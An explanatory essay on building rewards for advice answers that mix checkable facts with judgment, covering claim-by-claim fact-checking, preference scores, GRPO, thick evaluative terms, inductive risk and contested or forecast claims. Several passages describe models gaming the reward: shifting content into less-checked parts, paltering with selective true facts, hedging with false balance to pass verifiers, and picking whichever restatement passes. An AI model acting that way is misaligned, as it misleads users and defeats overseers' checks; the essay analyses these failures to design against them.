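# Rewarding answers that mix facts with judgment: checking the claims and scoring the rest

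## What mixed answers are and how they are rewarded

When people ask chatbots for advice about medicines, leases or pensions, a good answer combines checkable claims with judgment. A task whose good answers contain both is a mixed task. A checkable claim is a statement that available evidence can show to be true or false. The evaluative part is everything else in the answer, including its recommendations, the weight it gives each consideration, and its emphasis, order and tone.

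These chatbots run on language models, which write text one token (roughly a short word) at a time. Developers shape the answers partly through rewards. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. Facts and judgments need different scoring procedures, so one approach to mixed tasks is to fact-check the answer claim by claim, have a person or another model judge its quality, and merge the two results into a single reward. But answers may not split cleanly into facts and judgments, and a model may learn to move content into whichever part is checked less.

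### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A user with $20,000 to spare might ask whether to put it toward a 6.5% mortgage or into an index fund, which holds all the stocks in some market index. A language model that has already learned to answer questions will write a somewhat different reply each time, because it picks its tokens partly at random. Reinforcement learning relies on these differences. The model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. The slightly changed model then answers other questions, and the cycle repeats.

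In supervised fine-tuning, the usual earlier stage, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), works on whole responses and indicates which is better, including which kinds to avoid. This suits advice because nobody has to write out an ideal answer, and there is seldom one correct text to copy.

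One drawback is that the reward usually applies to the answer as a whole. If one of the eight sentences in a reply about the mortgage contains a false figure, and the reply scores below its rivals, training makes all eight sentences less likely. The correction concentrates on the false sentence only over many samples, where the same false figure appears alongside different sentences.

### Preference scores and verifiable rewards

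There are two standard ways to produce the number. In the first, people compare answers, and a second language model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In an early version, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four answers; comparisons between two answers later became the norm. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the reward model takes in a question and a response and outputs a single number. In the second method, developers ask a capable language model to judge the answers instead of people. Both methods produce a preference score.

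Verifiable rewards come from a test instead of a judge. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to add up all the prime numbers below 20, and a program gives 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. In another, the model has to write a short piece of code, and a program runs it against known inputs and outputs.

Neither method suits the mortgage question on its own. A preference score combines every quality of an answer into one number. In Lambert's example of a reply explaining opportunity cost, the reward model has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness together. Accuracy can easily get too little weight. A rater who compares two mortgage answers without looking up current interest rates will not mark down a wrong rate, and may even prefer that answer for its confident detail. Early preference training was also known to make answers longer for small gains in ranking.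 Replacing the human rater with a model doesn't fix the accuracy problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best models of the time struggled to judge the facts in long responses, because they themselves hallucinate (state falsehoods as if true).

Verifiable rewards fail because the mortgage question has no single correct answer to check against, and two careful advisers could recommend opposite things. Even the factual sentences in an answer can't be tested exactly, as arithmetic and code can; a person or a model has to find evidence and read it. Training on mathematics and code doesn't seem to make prose more factual either. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on six sets of questions requiring long factual answers. The models' rates of unsupported claims were about 10 and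 13 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of comparable models without the reasoning training. The researchers suspect that the training had concentrated on logical tasks and neglected factuality, though they did not isolate the cause.

The same team rewarded a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only for how well its answers did on an imperfect fact-check. Its factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports, rose from 45.0% to 69.7%. But when GPT-4o compared the new answers with the original model's for general helpfulness, it preferred the new ones only 43.5% of the time. The team attributed this to facts that were less relevant to the question. The gap between factual precision and helpfulness is even wider for advice, because a factual score doesn't measure whether the recommendation was sensible.

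### Group-relative training and the drift penalty

Most of the recent work on factual rewards uses the same training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose four answers to the mortgage question earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.6, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.22, which gives roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far any one update can go. The older method, PPO, needed a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

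Details vary. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used four and skipped the division.

When a combined reward is graded on the curve, each component affects training only through how much its scores differ between answers in the group. Points that every answer receives cancel out when the group average is subtracted. If all four mortgage answers get the same preference score, the factual score alone decides which way the model moves on that question, whatever weight the designer gave to preference.

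The second piece of standard equipment is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Every reward is a stand-in for what its designers want, and a model that optimizes hard enough will find answers that score well without being good. This is reward hacking. Since the starting model already writes reasonable answers, designers charge for departures from it. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the objective in its usual form, which in plain notation asks the model to maximize the average of

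reward − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability of the answer)

over the answers that it now writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price. With β at 0.04, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.09 from its reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to home. The idea was already in the 2019 and 2022 papers on human preferences; GRPO puts the penalty directly into the quantity it optimizes instead of subtracting it from each reward.

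The penalty matters more in a mixed task than it usually does. When a reward covers only the facts, nothing but the penalty limits changes in tone and recommendations. However, it discourages all changes, including those the designer hopes for.

### Extract, search, verify

The preference half of a combined reward can use existing methods with little change. The factual half needs a way to give an answer a numerical score for accuracy. The common method has three stages: splitting the answer into separate claims, searching for evidence on each, and having a verifier, usually a language model that reads the search results, decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

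The pattern goes back to *FActScore* by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who had language models write biographies of 183 people. They broke the texts into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each) and paid annotators to check each one against Wikipedia. Sentences were too coarse to score because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's atomic facts. Annotation cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves passages and has a language model check the facts. Its estimates of a model's overall score came within 2% of the human ones.

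They chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because these come fairly close to meeting the score's assumptions. The score assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Financial advice does badly on at least the second assumption. A wrong interest rate can overturn the recommendation, while a wrong founding date for the index fund would change nothing, yet both count as one error.

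The SAFE method (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single Wikipedia page with Google searches. It also added steps to rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone and to discard irrelevant facts. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that checking a single response with SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost about half a dollar without parallel processing.

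Both methods treat everything in a text, including opinions, as a fact to check. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instead extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state, and skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion. The number of verifiable claims per sentence varied widely by task: 0.03 in model-written stories, 0.92 in everyday chatbot conversations (probably the test set closest to advice) and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. Skipping opinions is fairer than marking them as unsupported, but it means that the pipeline doesn't assess the part of an advice answer that the user asked for.

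Speed was the remaining obstacle to using these methods in training, which requires scoring thousands of new answers. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *VeriFastScore* that, for a typical 14-sentence response, VeriScore extracts 23 claims, makes about 60 calls to models and search engines, and takes about 100 seconds. They trained one small model to extract and check all the claims in a single pass, which made the process 6.6 times faster. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept the separate stages but ran the requests in parallel, which took less than five seconds per answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped extraction; their verifier compares the whole answer with the retrieved documents and looks for contradictions. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) used these last two rewards as its reinforcement learning baselines, each with GRPO and a drift penalty.

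A claim-by-claim pipeline counts the extracted claims (T) and how many of them the evidence supports (F). Factual precision is F/T, and the answer's detail level is F. The factual score, which is the part of the reward that comes from the verdicts on those claims, is some function of T and F.

### An answer to the mortgage question

Here is an invented reply to the user with $20,000, sentence by sentence, with a first guess at where each sentence belongs.

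| | Sentence | Provisional label |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Paying down the mortgage earns you a certain 6.5% before tax. | Checkable, by reasoning from the loan terms; "certain" assumes a fixed rate |
| S2 | That saves you about $1,300 in the first year. | Checkable, by arithmetic (6.5% of $20,000) |
| S3 | US stocks have returned about 10% a year over the past century. | Checkable against market records; assume that they support it |
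| S4 | Stocks will probably beat 6.5% over the next ten years. | A forecast with a stated degree of confidence; no evidence can settle it today |
| S5 | Mortgage rates are now below 5%. | Checkable and tied to a date; assume that it is false |
| S6 | Six months of expenses is a reasonable reserve. | Evaluative, though it leans on common professional advice |
| S7 | If the debt costs you sleep, paying it down is better. | Evaluative, and dependent on the user's feelings |
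| S8 | I would pay down the mortgage. | Evaluative: the recommendation itself |

Given these labels, a pipeline should extract four claims (S1, S2, S3 and S5) and find support for three, so factual precision is 0.75. If the model learns to leave out S5, precision rises to 1 and the answer improves, as the system's designers hoped. S8 doesn't affect the score in either case.

Some of the labels are debatable. S6 looks like an opinion, but a checker could easily confirm a related claim, that many financial advisers suggest such a reserve. S4 will be true or false in ten years, and a forecaster could already say whether "probably" is too strong. S5 is plainly factual, but it also supports the judgment. If new mortgages really cost less than 5%, the user's 6.5% would look expensive, so a judge who believed S5 might give S8 a higher preference score.

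The first step in building a reward for answers like this one is to settle those borderline cases by deciding which sentences count as fact and which as judgment, because every later score depends on that decision. Claims that are contested, uncertain or tied to a date also need rules before checking starts. The next steps are to extract the claims, give a verdict on each, and separately score stated confidence, such as the "probably" in S4. The resulting factual score can then be combined with a preference score. The combination needs testing both before training and during it, when the model is learning to produce answers that score well.

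## Where facts and values can be separated in advice, and where they cannot

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, treats every recommendation as a combination of estimates about the world and facts about what a person wants. This gives a good reason to expect that the two parts of advice can be separated cleanly, and each could have its own score. Separating them is harder when the advice is written in ordinary sentences.

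### Advice as probabilities and utilities

In the standard theory, a choice depends on two kinds of number. A probability measures how likely an outcome is if the person takes a given option, and a utility measures how much the person values that outcome. The expected utility of an option is

EU(option) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the option) × U(outcome)

and the best option is the one with the highest total. Evidence bears on the probabilities. The utilities belong to the person who is choosing. So a fact-checker could score an adviser's probabilities, a judge who knows the user could score the utilities, and a program could check the arithmetic.

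Here is how that would work for S8 in the mortgage answer, "I would pay down the mortgage", with invented numbers. Suppose the $20,000 would grow in ten years to $55,000 in the index fund if markets do well, and to $25,000 if they do badly. Putting it toward the mortgage instead would cut the debt remaining after ten years by about $37,500 (6.5% compounded), provided the user keeps up the same monthly payments.

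Only the relative spacing of utilities matters, so we can set the utility of the good stock outcome to 100 and the bad one to 0. The mortgage outcome then gets a number u in between, such that the user would be equally content with the smaller mortgage or with a gamble that gives a u% chance of the good stock outcome and otherwise the bad one. If p is the probability that markets do well, the fund's expected utility is 100p, so paying down the mortgage is better whenever u is above 100p.

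| User | u | p | Expected utility of the fund | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values every dollar equally | 42 | 0.6 | 60 | Index fund |
| Loses sleep over debt | 75 | 0.6 | 60 | Mortgage |
| Loses sleep over debt | 75 | 0.8 | 80 | Index fund |

Two users who agree about the stock market should do opposite things, because they feel differently about debt. But if the chance of a good decade turns out to be 0.8, even the anxious user should switch to the fund. On this analysis, S8 is close to a calculation. S4 ("Stocks will probably beat 6.5%") gives a rough p, S7 ("If the debt costs you sleep") gives a rough u, and a grader can check whether the recommendation follows from them.

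But S8 contains neither number. Suppose the true p is 0.6 and the user values every dollar equally, so the fund is the better choice. An adviser who wrongly puts p at 0.4 will recommend the mortgage, since 42 is more than 40. An adviser who has p right but mistakes the user for an anxious one will also recommend the mortgage. Both advisers write the same sentence, so a rater who sees only that sentence can't tell which mistake to penalize.

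### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Advisers seldom write down utilities. They call a fund "safe", a fee "excessive" or a reserve "reasonable", and philosophers call such words thick terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* traces the phrase "thick concept" to Bernard Williams, who in 1985 described these concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Calling an investment safe gives the user a reason to buy it, but whether the word fits depends on how the investment behaves. Thin terms such as "good" and "ought" evaluate without describing much.

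The philosopher R. M. Hare thought people could always detach the evaluation from a thick term. A speaker can use "rude" purely as a description by saying it in a certain tone or putting it in scare quotes. If Hare was right, a verifier could check the descriptive part of "safe" and leave the evaluation to someone else.

John McDowell argued against this. If the descriptive part alone settled what a thick term applies to, an outsider with no grasp of the term's evaluative point could learn to apply it correctly to new cases. He thought no such outsider could do this with a word like "chaste". In a passage that the Mises Review quotes, Hilary Putnam similarly objected that nobody can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using the word itself or a synonym.

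A version of McDowell's problem arises when a verifier has to judge whether an investment is safe. A list of safe investments, such as insured deposits and short-term government bonds, doesn't settle whether an annuity that charges a large fee for early withdrawal is also safe. The verifier has to take into account what the user wants safety for, because someone who needs the money next year wants something different from someone who needs an income for life.

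Writers can avoid some of this by defining their terms. Dupré's *Fact and Value* gives the example "Sam is a violent little boy", which in ordinary speech criticizes Sam and probably his parents too. A psychologist could define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, and anyone could then check the claim by counting. Dupré doesn't think this removes the value judgment, because the definition is only useful if people care about violence, and people who want the number also want to know whether it is high or bad.

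That is a fair objection to value-free science, but it matters less to someone building a reward. The verifier can check the number of acts against the threshold while someone else argues about what the threshold should be. Likewise, a "safe" investment could be defined as one with less than a 5% chance of losing a tenth of its value within a year. The verifier can test that, and the judge can ask whether it is the right test for a user who won't touch the money for thirty years and faces a greater risk from inflation.

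Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, attacks the belief that ethical judgments lie entirely outside the realm of fact, but he still accepts a modest distinction between ethical judgments and other kinds. He considers it "useful in some contexts", much as it can be useful to separate chemical judgments from the rest. A class can have members even if its edges are vague. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, takes a similarly practical view of "mixed claims", which are empirical generalizations about things like health and well-being whose definitions rest on a normative standard. She argues that science should keep them and develop principles for their proper use. A reward designer can likewise keep claims about what is "safe" and develop principles for using the word.

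### How much evidence is enough

Values also affect sentences that contain no evaluative words. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk.

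A little algebra shows the size of the effect. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the cost of asserting it if it is false, and b the cost of withholding it if it is true. Asserting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × b. Asserting is better when

p > a ÷ (a + b)

If a wrong founding date for an index fund does as much harm as a missing one, the threshold for accepting the date is 0.5. If wrongly telling a patient that two medicines don't interact is 49 times as harmful as leaving out that reassurance when it is true, the threshold is 0.98. Evidence that makes each claim 90% likely is therefore more than enough to accept the date, but far too weak to accept the claim about the medicines. Applying one cutoff to every claim in effect treats a wrong date and a wrong reassurance as equally serious, even if the verifier's designer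 didn't intend that.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, shows that value judgments can enter an investigation when researchers classify their data, before anyone draws a conclusion about policy. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Calling the doubtful slides cancerous risks needlessly strict regulation, while calling them healthy risks leaving people exposed. According to Douglas, an industry-sponsored rereading helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

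The usual defense is that experts should report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. A verifier could return 0.9 for both claims, and the designer could then apply a different threshold to each. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. Douglas adds that experts can't always calculate a precise probability in practice. Epidemiologists, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well enough to account for them precisely in the analysis.

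The defenders still have a good point, because the remaining decision usually matters less. The difference between 88% and 90% likely affects the decision to assert a claim only if the threshold falls between those figures. Philosophers dispute whether real advisers can work this way. Some have pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which grades the uncertainty of its findings, as proof that they can, but *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for science advisers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. A verifier that may answer only "supported" or "unsupported" is in much the same position.

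Douglas holds that evidence describes the world, that values state goals, and that neither can be derived from the other. A claim needs more evidence when an error would do more harm, but that doesn't make the claim any less true. Rudner proposed that scientists be precise about which value judgments they are making. Following this, the designer of a reward would choose the evidence thresholds openly, with stricter ones for claims that could do serious harm if wrong, and the verifier would apply them.

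### True sentences that carry a judgment

Here are two short replies to the user with the mortgage. One reads: "Paying down the mortgage earns you 6.5% with no market risk. US stocks lost more than a third of their value in 2008." The other reads: "US stocks have returned about 10% a year over the past century. At that rate, $20,000 becomes about $52,000 in ten years." Each reply contains two claims, and evidence supports all four, so both have a factual precision of 1 and a detail level of 2. But the first encourages the user to pay down the mortgage, and the second encourages the user to buy stocks.

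An adviser who picks two facts out of fifty is making a judgment about which facts matter. Fact-checkers make the same kind of choice when they decide which claims are worth their time. In *AFaCTA*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) separate whether a sentence can be verified from whether it is worth checking. They cite earlier researchers who regard check-worthiness as subjective, since it depends on people's knowledge and politics. For example, a climate scientist may find it self-evident that climate change is an immediate threat, while a skeptic may think that claim needs checking.

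Defenders of the fact-value distinction can accept all this. Rudner describes a similar argument, that scientists' values guide their choice of problems. Empirically minded philosophers replied that this choice comes before the investigation and is not part of its methods. By the same reasoning, choosing what to include and emphasize belongs entirely to the evaluative part of an answer, and whether each sentence is true is a separate question.

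This works for classifying sentences, but it gives the preference judge a task that requires factual knowledge. A rater who has never heard of the 2008 crash won't notice that the optimistic reply left it out. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and researchers have measured it in language models, so this gap matters in practice.

A designer can make more of a reply checkable by spelling out what it implies. The pessimistic reply suggests that stocks are likely to lose money over the period that matters to this user, and a verifier could check that claim against market history. But because the claim is only implied, the verifier would have to guess what a typical reader will infer, and readers infer different things.

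### Facts about the user that the answer leaves out

S8 also depends on facts that are not in the answer. Suppose the user owes $20,000 on a credit card at 22%. That debt costs about $4,400 a year in interest, while paying down the mortgage saves $1,300. The user should almost certainly pay off the card, however anxious the mortgage makes them. S8 would then be bad advice because of a fact about the user's finances that no search engine could find.

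The website Ordinary Philosophy notes a similar problem with research on well-being. A finding such as "Pro-social behavior increases the givers' subjective well-being" may not apply to a particular reader, either because the reader reasonably rejects the researchers' values or because the finding describes kinds of people, not individuals. In the first case the reader needs advice built on other goals, and in the second, different evidence.

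Those who want to separate facts from values can reply that the adviser should state the missing facts as conditions. "If you have no costlier debt, an adequate cash reserve and no fee for early repayment, I would pay down the mortgage" is better than S8, and a judge can compare each condition with what the user said. The adviser could also ask the user for these facts. Expected-utility theory can account for them because they change the outcomes and their probabilities without changing the user's values.

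An adviser can't list every condition that a recommendation depends on, though. The user might be about to move abroad or inherit a house. A workable rule is to state only conditions that are reasonably likely to fail and would reverse the recommendation if they did. Applying the rule takes judgment, but a reader can at least see which conditions the adviser chose.

### How annotators and judges draw the line

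Ni and colleagues ran into these difficulties when they labeled sentences from US governors' speeches as factual claims or not. Earlier projects had often excluded all opinions. Under that rule, a speaker can keep the false claim "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" from being checked by putting "I believe" in front of it, which makes it count as an opinion. The researchers call this the opinion-with-fact problem. They count a sentence as a factual claim if it explicitly presents some verifiable fact, even if it also expresses an opinion. For example, a governor who expresses gratitude that a storm killed nobody has made a checkable claim about deaths.

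They count a fact as verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker. "Birmingham is small" is too vague. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is better, but the checker still doesn't know whether to compare area or population. "Birmingham is small in population size, compared to London" is specific enough, because the checker knows to look up the two populations.

Two experts, working separately from written guidelines, applied these definitions to 816 sentences from four speeches. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.69. On a smaller set of tweets about COVID-19, it was 0.58. The experts disagreed mainly over whether a sentence was specific enough to verify, and they settled those cases by discussion.

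The team also had GPT-4 label each sentence in three ways: a quick yes or no, a step-by-step extraction of the factual part, and a staged debate over whether the sentence contained anything verifiable. The three methods agreed on 49% of the sentences. On those, GPT-4 matched the final labels 98.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the experts' original labels. On the other 51%, GPT-4 matched only 74.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the experts. So about half of the sentences were easy to sort, and the rest were much harder for the model. Newer models would probably do better, but they wouldn't remove the vagueness that divided the experts. Facts and values may also be easier or harder to separate in political speeches than in advice.

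Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, handled the boundary less carefully when evaluating personal-finance advice. Language models ranked answers to 504 questions from Reddit separately for accuracy, plausibility and relevance. The accuracy score was supposed to cover only the correctness of the financial concepts, calculations and advice, but the judges also had to penalize "wrong or harmful guidance" and concepts misapplied to the user's situation. "Harmful" is a thick term, and a judge who applies it to S8 needs a view on how much risk the user should bear. An answer could therefore lose accuracy points because the judge dislikes the recommendation, even if every figure is right.

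Theerthala compared two judges' rankings of models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the judges put every pair of models in the same order. Tau was 0.69 for relevance but 0.62 for accuracy, the same as for plausibility. If accuracy were the objective part of the evaluation, the judges should have agreed about it most. They may have disagreed about harm, or one may have had its facts wrong, and the figures don't show which.

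The scoring could miss important omissions. The accuracy judges had instructions to ignore partial coverage. The relevance judges penalized answers that skipped part of the question, but they also marked down extra material that wasn't pertinent. An answer that left out an important risk could do well on both scores if the user never asked about that risk. Scoring schemes for professional advice often list required content to prevent this.

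### Sorting a sentence into a fact and a standard

The practical approach is to separate fact from value within each sentence instead of labeling the whole sentence as one or the other. Ni and colleagues' second route already extracts the factual part. A reward for mixed tasks also has to keep the rest, which is usually the standard that something must meet to count as safe, reasonable or better. The procedure has five steps.

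1. Rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense alone, and remove framing such as "I believe" or "happily". Keep words such as "probably", because they state a degree of confidence that can itself be right or wrong.
2. Replace each evaluative word with the test it stands for in this answer.
3. Check whether the thing described passes the test, and demand stronger evidence where an error would do more harm.
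4. Give the test itself to the preference judge, who decides whether it suits this user and question.
5. For a recommendation, write down the facts about the user that would reverse it if they were false, and compare them with what the user said.

Applied to the mortgage answer, the procedure gives the following result.

| | Fact to check | Standard for the preference judge |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The loan has a fixed rate of 6.5% and no fee for early repayment | Whether a guaranteed saving deserves first place in the answer |
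| S2 | 6.5% of $20,000 is $1,300 | None |
| S3 | US stocks have returned about 10% a year over the past century | Whether a century of US returns is the right comparison |
| S4 | The chance that stocks beat 6.5% over ten years | How high a chance deserves the word "probably" |
| S5 | New mortgages cost less than 5% (false) | None |
| S6 | Six months of expenses would outlast most spells of unemployment | A reserve should outlast most spells of unemployment |
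| S7 | None | Peace of mind can outweigh a higher expected return |
| S8 | The user has no costlier debt and an adequate reserve | How much weight to give security against growth |

S4 shows that some restated claims aren't ready to check, because forecasts and disputed evidence need their own rules. S6 shows a weakness in the second step, because the same word can be restated as different facts. In the table, "reasonable" becomes "long enough to outlast most spells of unemployment", but it could equally have become "in line with what most financial advisers suggest". A verifier might support one of these claims and reject the other, so if the rewriting model can choose freely between them, it may choose whichever passes.

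The designer should set the standard before the verifier looks for evidence. If the user has stated a purpose, such as getting through a job loss, the standard should come from that. Otherwise it can come from a recognized professional guideline. If there is neither, any standard the rewriting model supplied would add a claim that the answer never made, so it is better to leave the whole sentence to the preference judge.

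## Claims that are contested, probabilistic or tied to a date

Rewriting advice as facts and standards still leaves some factual claims that don't fit a true-or-false verdict. Experts disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes. Nobody can yet know whether stocks will beat 6.5% over the next ten years (S4). "Mortgage rates are now below 5%" (S5) can be true in March and false in September. A verifier that has to call every claim true or false will get many of these wrong, and a model trained on its verdicts can learn bad habits, such as describing settled questions as controversial.

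### Why a claim is contested

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had expert annotators read the Google results for 458 queries and explain any disagreement between the pages. They found no conflict for 161 queries. For 115, the pages gave different answers that could all be right, and for another 115 they gave opposing opinions or research findings. Outdated pages explained 62 conflicts, and errors explained only five. The team picked queries that were likely to produce conflict, so ordinary searches would give a different mix.

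Disagreement over definitions is the easiest to score. For example, some pages list King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia as the world's biggest airport because they go by land area, while others list Atlanta's because they go by passengers. If the answer specifies a measure, the verifier can check the claim against it. If it doesn't, a reasonable rule is to count the claim as supported only if it holds on every common measure.

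Specifying whom a claim covers also resolves some disputes about evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) discusses the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A verifier could split this into two claims, one for each group, and rule on each.

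Thin evidence is a different problem, because the sources neither confirm the claim nor contradict it. The instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention it, since the opposite rule would inflate the count of false claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) instead has instructions to treat a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it. That makes some sense for rumors about major events, since real ones would have been reported. In advice, it would penalize a true remark about a small local lender as harshly as an invented interest rate. "Insufficient" is the better verdict there, preferably after a second search.

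In the remaining cases, good sources disagree about a well-defined claim. More searching won't resolve the disagreement, and models often pick a side anyway. Xu gave four recent models 150 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, all with evidence that annotators had labeled as conflicting. The models saw the same evidence and could answer "conflicting", and the prompt included three worked examples of that verdict. They still ruled for or against the claim in 21% to 48% of cases. When the prompt only named the four possible verdicts, they did so in 59% to 64% of cases. Older judges that had no "conflicting" option picked a side 84% to 89% of the time.

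These figures depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which Xu could not confirm independently, and "refuted" seems a defensible reading of the hypoxia evidence. But the models often detected conflicting evidence without reflecting it in their verdicts. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 answered yes for 66% and 62%, respectively, of the claims on which they had picked a side.

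A designer can ask the model whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, then have a program check the verdict against those answers. The checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) does this. If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the program accepts only "conflicting" and replaces any other verdict with "not enough information". Such steps help only partly. When Xu had four models list the evidence on each side before ruling, three picked a side less often, but about half of the errors remained. The strongest model improved mostly by answering "conflicting" more often, even when the evidence was one-sided.

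### Scoring the claim or the report of a dispute

An answer could say "Fasting helps people with type 2 diabetes" or "Studies disagree about whether fasting helps people with type 2 diabetes". If the evidence is mixed, the verdict on the first claim is close to random. The second is a better claim to check because evidence can settle whether studies disagree.

However, scoring whether a reported dispute exists can reward false balance, which means presenting a settled question as open. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the answer to a settled question. If it states the answer, it has a 90% chance of a "supported" verdict. If it writes "experts disagree", the chance is close to 100%, because the verifier will nearly always find at least one dissenter. Whenever the model has any doubt, hedging is therefore more likely to pass. "Doctors disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" would pass,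 because a search turns up a few doctors who say vaccines do.

Cattan and colleagues saw a version of this trade-off when they changed only the prompt. They wanted the model to answer questions without conflict directly and to summarize contested ones neutrally. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only 36% of contested questions correctly; when it failed, it typically gave one side or leaned heavily toward it. When the prompt also described the kinds of conflict, success on contested questions rose to 70%, but success on questions without conflict fell from 78% to 71%. Many of the failures on settled and dated questions were needless hedges. Training on a reward could push a model much further toward such hedging than a prompt does.

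One remedy is to decide whether the question is settled before the verifier reads the answer. If it is settled, "experts disagree" counts as a false claim. An answer to a contested question earns nothing for stating either side as fact, and a report of the dispute has to describe the weight of the evidence in terms specific enough to check, such as "a few small studies found a benefit". The verifier also has to confirm that the dissenters exist. The checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* makes a second model call for claims with phrases such as "according to", to check whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

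The weak point is sorting the questions by type of conflict. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested models on 406 of the Google team's queries. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified the type correctly 70% of the time, and eleven cheaper models did so 50% to 67% of the time. With 30% of the labels wrong, the strict rules would often penalize good answers. But each question needs only one label, so a person can assign it and the pipeline can reuse it for every answer the model writes to that question during training.

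### Forecasts: outcomes, base rates and reasons

A forecast needs precise terms before anyone can score it. The instructions for the forecasting agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) begin with the exact event, the source that will measure it and the date, because a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero. For S4, someone has to specify the stock index, the starting day, and whether dividends and inflation count.

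The most direct test of a probability is to wait for the outcome, but one outcome is weak evidence. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so a failure can't show that the 70% was wrong. A failure is only slightly more likely if the true chance was 60% (0.4 against 0.3). As Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, each question gives a single draw from the distribution that the forecaster is trying to describe. Even 100 unrelated questions are barely enough to tell 70% from 60%. If 70% is right for all of them, between 61 and 79 of the events will usually happen. If the true chance is 60%, the count will still land in that range nearly half the time.

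Waiting ten years to check S4 is impractical during training, so researchers use questions that have already been resolved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where traders bet on events. They based the reward on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. With another 100,000 machine-made questions added to the training and seven forecasts combined per test question, the model scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market.

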